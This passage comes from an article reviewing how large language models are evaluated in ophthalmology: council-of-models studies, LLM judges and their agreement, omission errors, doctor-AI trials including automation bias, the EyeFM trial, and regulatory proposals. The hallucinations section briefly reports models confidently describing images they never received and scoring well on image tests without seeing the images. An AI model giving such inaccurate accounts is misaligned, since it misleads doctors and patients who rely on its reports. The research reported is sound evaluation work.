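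Even for the open-source council, the evidence is mixed. The first judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rated 22% of the council's answers harmful, compared with 28% for its safest member. The second judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated 36% of the council's answers harmful, compared with 32% for GLM 4.7. A council also needs nine responses per case, while a single model needs one.

#### How far to trust the harm figures

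No ophthalmologist systematically marked the 1,500 answers. The two judges almost always agreed on whether a diagnosis was correct, but they disagreed about harm in 17.6% of cases. Researchers often express agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.824, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.56 given how often each judge called an answer harmful. This gives a kappa of 0.60. For severity of harm, kappa was only 0.37.

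The o4-mini judge was also much stricter. It rated 33.2% of answers from single flagship models harmful and 19% of the council's, nearly double the 10% of council answers that Claude Opus 4.6 rated harmful. The percentages are therefore rough, but both judges found all three councils safer than their members' average. Neither judge seems to have favoured its own company's models. Claude Opus 4.6 rated GPT-5.2 Pro the safest of the flagship models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost the worst.

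Marking by LLM can work, although *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different LLM judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. It seems to work better when doctors have already decided what counts as harm. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists and other physicians first rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases. The automatic marker only had to match a model's advice to those ratings, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

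Misaghi and colleagues' scoring rules also counted a wrong diagnosis as harmful, so councils could look safer just by being more accurate. Accuracy explains less than half of the gain in safety. Per 100 cases, the flagship council gave 12.5 fewer harmful answers than its members did on average, but made only about 4 fewer wrong diagnoses.

A harder problem is that every case was synthetic and contained only text, with the examination findings supplied. Models still misread scans, so a system that had to identify those findings itself would probably give more harmful advice. However, the vignettes became public only after the models' training data ended, so data contamination is less of a concern than with the FRCOphth questions.

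### Hallucinations and omissions

Hallucination is the best-known danger of LLMs, and it also occurs with eye images. The survey *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a model that reported signs of glaucoma in a photograph of a cat's eye. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models confidently described images they had never received. They also cite models that scored well on image tests without seeing the images, which is a reason to be careful with any score in this area.

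One way to measure the problem is to check how often a model guesses when it could decline to answer. *Advanced analysis of leading large language models for diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on 100 photographs of the back of the eye. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52% right and declined to diagnose 8%, while Mixtral 8×22B got 46% right and declined 19%. If refusals counted as incorrect, Claude gave a wrong diagnosis for about 40 images and Mixtral for about 35, so Claude would have misled a doctor more often despite its higher score. Both models are now old, and GPT-4.5 did better than either, with 65% right.

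A doctor who looks at the scan may catch an invented finding because it appears in the text, but an omission is harder to notice. Fecso and colleagues point out that a reader can dismiss a wrong box at a glance but has nothing to check when the model misses a finding.

Omissions also seem to cause most of the serious harm. Wu and colleagues based their cases on real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They distinguished errors of commission (recommending something inappropriate) from errors of omission (leaving out something the patient needs). Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Misaghi and colleagues cite 76.6%, from an earlier version of the paper.

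Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was better than none. Their ten specialties did not include ophthalmology. Their marker was strict and often counted a step as missing if the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

The pattern in the eye cases is similar but weaker. The rates below come from the 1,200 answers by single models and the 300 by councils.

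| Why the judge rated an answer harmful | Single models, per 100 answers | Councils, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Omission only | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| Commission only | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 10.2 | 3.3 |

Councils left things out less often than single models did, but they reduced other errors more, so omissions made up a larger share of the remaining harm. Potentially severe harm fell from about 4.7 to 2 per 100 answers. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council may discard a sound recommendation because its members don't all make it. The format may also have caused some of the omissions, because the researchers allowed every model exactly five management steps of one sentence each.

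Wu and colleagues also tried teams of models, and found that they outperformed the best single model only when a strong model did the final review. Misaghi and colleagues chose which models would act as chairs by their rank on a public leaderboard for general chatbots, so they may not have picked the best reviewers of eye cases.

Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist doctors access to GPT-5.4. The doctors wrote better plans than they did with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested, so a human reviewer doesn't automatically fill gaps in a plan.

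## Clinicians working with a model, and the evaluation Keane's group asks for

Sevgi and colleagues measured what ophthalmologists do with a model's advice, using the same 100 written cases as Misaghi and colleagues.

### Nine ophthalmologists and AMIE

The five case authors worked in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. They picked conditions that a general ophthalmologist should recognise, using a standard handbook, an American examination outline and the BCSC, and they could look things up as they wrote. One case describes a 51-year-old man with no symptoms who has a raised, dark, 4 mm growth on his left iris, and the right answer is iris melanoma, a cancer.

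Nine ophthalmologists from London, Tübingen and Basel then answered the cases. Three were residents (still in training), three were fellows (training further in a subspecialty) and three were consultants. One doctor of each grade answered each case, which made 300 answers. The doctors listed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood and wrote a plan for tests and treatment. They then read AMIE's answer, which ranked the possible diagnoses with arguments for and against each, and could revise their own.

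| Who answered | First diagnosis correct before reading AMIE's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |
| All nine | 83.7% | 87.3% |

AMIE alone got 83% right, so the doctors with AMIE did better than either the doctors or AMIE alone. Researchers call this complementarity. The gain was 11 more correct first choices out of 300. On a score that also gave credit for ranking the right diagnosis second or third, the improvement was statistically significant overall (p = 0.0014), but not for the residents.

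Oddly, the residents started out ahead of the consultants. Sevgi and colleagues suggest this is because residents see a wider range of eye disease and are closer to their examinations. But with only three doctors in each grade, one unusually good or bad performer could also explain the gap.

A bigger problem is that no doctor took a second look at a case without AMIE. People sometimes correct themselves on rereading, so some of the 11 might have happened without it. The totals also don't show how often doctors replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. At least one resident must have done so after reading AMIE's answer, because the residents' correct answers fell from 90 to 89.

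The doctors changed their management plans in 38.2% of cases, most often by adding or specifying tests. For example, an order for "orbital imaging" became an MRI of the brain and orbits with contrast, the kind of scan that all six models failed to choose in the FRCOphth question. If a model reminds doctors of steps they would have left out, it could prevent a good deal of harm. However, Sevgi and colleagues warn that busy doctors often write down only the next step, so AMIE's list may have prompted them to record things they already intended to do. One doctor complained of "too many diagnostics/treatments". Nobody scored the revised plans, so the study can't show whether they were safer.

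#### The reference answers had gaps

In a second task, the same doctors compared AMIE's answers with the case authors' reference answers without knowing which was which. Overall, they preferred AMIE's 52.7% of the time, but residents chose AMIE's in 67% of comparisons and consultants in 36%. The doctors judged the recommended tests appropriate and comprehensive in 88.7% of ratings for AMIE and 56.0% for the case authors. For treatments, the figures were 82.3% and 54.0%.

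This doesn't establish that AMIE plans better than an ophthalmologist, because AMIE was prompted to give all the necessary investigations, while the case authors wrote in their usual style with no set format. But the finding matters for the council study, because Misaghi and colleagues used those reference answers as the ground truth. If a reference answer leaves out a necessary test, a judge that relies on it may miss the same omission in a model's answer. The judge may also mark sound extra advice as unsafe. The harm rates in that study are therefore less certain than the disagreement between its two judges suggests.

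### What Keane and his co-authors ask for

Keane's papers and reviews include several requests about how researchers should test these models. All of these publications have several authors, so the requests are shared positions.

The earliest request came after GPT-4 did well in examinations. In *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, Chia, Antaki and colleagues (2024) wrote that the real challenge was to show that LLMs are useful in the clinic. They recommended a framework from other researchers that checks answers for incorrect information, agreement with clinical consensus, omissions, the extent and likelihood of harm, and bias. They also wanted models to express uncertainty when a task goes beyond their training data.

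A second review, *Foundation models in ophthalmology: opportunities and challenges* (Sevgi, Ruffell and colleagues, 2024), focuses more on images. It argues that models that combine several kinds of data, as clinicians do, offer the greatest opportunity, but that ophthalmology lacks the high-quality, standardised datasets needed to build them.

Later papers make narrower requests based on gaps in their own tests. Abbas and colleagues included only one question with an image, so they ask for more varied imaging. They also call for clinician-in-the-loop studies, in which the clinician makes the final decision. Misaghi and colleagues want councils tested in the same way, in studies that follow care as it happens.

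Sevgi and colleagues are the most specific about what a trial should measure. Their list includes time to referral, missed warning signs, whether patients follow the advice, and whether results differ by language, device or access to care. They suggest starting with services such as smartphone-supported triage of red eyes in primary care.

### Does a doctor catch the model's errors?

The case for keeping a clinician in the loop assumes that the clinician will correct more of the model's answers than they spoil. Suppose a model is wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases. The doctor corrects a fraction $c$ of those errors, but also replaces a fraction $o$ of the right answers with wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

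$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o$$

The more accurate a model is, the more it matters that the doctor reviewing its answers leaves the right ones alone. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong. If the doctor corrects five of the errors but changes five of the 90 right answers to wrong ones, 10 decisions are still wrong. If the model made only four errors and the doctor corrected half of them, changing five right answers to wrong ones would leave seven wrong decisions, three more than the model made alone.

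#### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether doctors with AI training would still rely too heavily on a model when using it was voluntary. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into some of the other group's suggestions.

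According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and doctors with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The researchers planted errors in only three of the six cases. If the other three were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors must have been about 23 percentage points lower.

These doctors had training, didn't have to use the model and could reject anything it suggested, but many of the errors still got past them. The trial shows that a doctor's review is an unreliable safeguard when the model is wrong. It doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. It also doesn't show how often harm would occur in practice, since a good model would not make a serious mistake in half of its cases.

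One ophthalmologist in the AMIE study described how this can happen: "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement."

#### When the model does better alone

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), doctors with access to an LLM did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, and the model alone outperformed both groups. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes this as a wider pattern in complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that these tasks are only part of a doctor's work.

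Something similar may now be true of the AMIE cases. The flagship models in the council study averaged 90.8% correct diagnoses on their own, compared with 87.3% for the doctors who had AMIE's help. The two studies marked answers differently, so the 3.5-point gap is imprecise. But AMIE was about as accurate as the doctors who used it, and a study with a much stronger model might not find that doctors and the model complement each other in the same way.

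*Co-Annotator* (2026), which presents an AI tool for macular degeneration, attributes such failures to misplaced trust and poor interaction design. It also cites work in dermatology and pathology in which clinicians and AI did better together than either did alone because they handled different parts of the job. This suggests that asking a doctor to approve an AI's finished answer may be a poor way to combine the two.

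### A randomised trial with eye patients

The best evidence in favour of clinicians working with a model comes from a trial that Keane co-authored. *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of EyeFM, a vision-language model built for eye care. The team trained it on clinical text and 14.5 million eye images of five types, according to *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026).

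The trial took place at a retinal screening centre in China, with 668 participants. The researchers randomly assigned 16 ophthalmologists to work with or without EyeFM, and experts determined the correct diagnoses.

| Outcome | With EyeFM | Without EyeFM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Patients who followed self-management advice | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

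The first row shows a gain of about one more correct diagnosis for every six patients, much larger than in the AMIE study. A later analysis found that the ophthalmologists were better at confirming that an eye was normal, while EyeFM was better at detecting disease. This may explain the gain, since each could make up for the other's weakness.

Ashraf and colleagues, who work at Moorfields and UCL, point out that the trial covered one centre, mostly middle-aged people and mainly common retinal diseases. It didn't follow patients for long enough to see whether they kept more of their sight. Each group had only eight doctors, so a difference in skill between the groups could explain part of the gap, despite the large number of patients. Even with EyeFM, about two-thirds of the patients advised to see a specialist did not follow the advice, which limits how much a better diagnosis can achieve.

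The result shows that researchers can run the kind of trial Keane and his co-authors ask for. It does not apply to ChatGPT or other general-purpose models, which still misread many retinal scans.

### Rules before use

Naleer and Naleer argue that hospitals should not wait for such trials before setting rules, because doctors are already free to use LLMs. In the UK, a doctor can open a general-purpose chatbot in clinic without approval from the MHRA, which regulates medical devices. NHS guidance makes the supervising clinician responsible for decisions but does not specifically cover using LLMs for letters or triage. When Naleer and Naleer wrote in September 2026, the Royal College of Ophthalmologists had not issued guidance on LLMs.

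Sevgi, Ruffell and colleagues note, however, that an application that diagnoses patients directly could count as a medical device and need approval. The gap is therefore widest for ordinary chatbots that individual doctors adopt for paperwork.

Naleer and Naleer want hospitals to audit a model's output against clinical standards before adopting it, and to tell patients when AI has helped write a message to them. They also call for legal rules on who is liable for harm. They propose that, in the meantime, a qualified clinician countersign every AI-assisted communication to a patient, and that staff label AI-assisted text in the medical record and report suspected errors.

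Countersigning depends on the same human check that often failed in the trial with planted errors. It makes someone responsible for the letter, but a clinician running late may still sign a wrong one. An audit before adoption is probably better protection, because auditors have time to look for mistakes and can compare many answers at once.

Their other main demand is separate results for different groups of patients. Diabetic eye disease disproportionately affects South Asian people, and glaucoma is more common and more severe in Afro-Caribbean people. A model could have a good average score but give worse advice to the patients most at risk. Naleer and Naleer argue that without separate results, nobody would know whether this was happening. They do not measure such a difference in LLMs themselves.

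### How researchers have tested models so far

The systematic review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) shows that most research was far from meeting these requests. It covers 187 studies published up to November 2024, before the EyeFM trial.

| What the studies did | Number out of 187 |
|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 176 |
| Compared models with ophthalmologists | 63 |
| Used data that clearly came from real patients | 45 |
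| Tested a language other than English | 24 |
| Included images | 19 |
| Measured calibration or uncertainty | 5 |
| Tested a model in a real clinic | 4 |

None of the four studies in real clinics was a randomised trial.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the diagnoses it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is especially useful to a reviewing doctor, who can't check everything with equal care and needs to know which answers to doubt. AMIE attached a confidence score to each diagnosis, but such a score helps only if it is accurate, and just five of the 187 studies looked at calibration or uncertainty.

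The reviewers also pooled 28 results on open-ended diagnosis and found an average accuracy of 59.4%, but the results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular model or clinic. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4, at 64.9% compared with 55.9%. The reviewers think this is probably because one study gave 422 unusually hard cases to GPT-4 alone. A better model can therefore score lower when the models are tested on different sets of cases.

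To fix this, the review proposes testing in three phases. Researchers would first run each new model on a shared public benchmark that includes images and written cases, which would take hours instead of months. They would then compare its answers with old patient records whose outcomes are known. The third phase would take place in a clinic, starting in a "silent mode" in which the model processes real cases but only the investigators see its output, so they can count its errors before any doctor can act on them. Doctors would next use it in a pilot where a human can always override it, and finally in a randomised trial that records safety problems as they happen.
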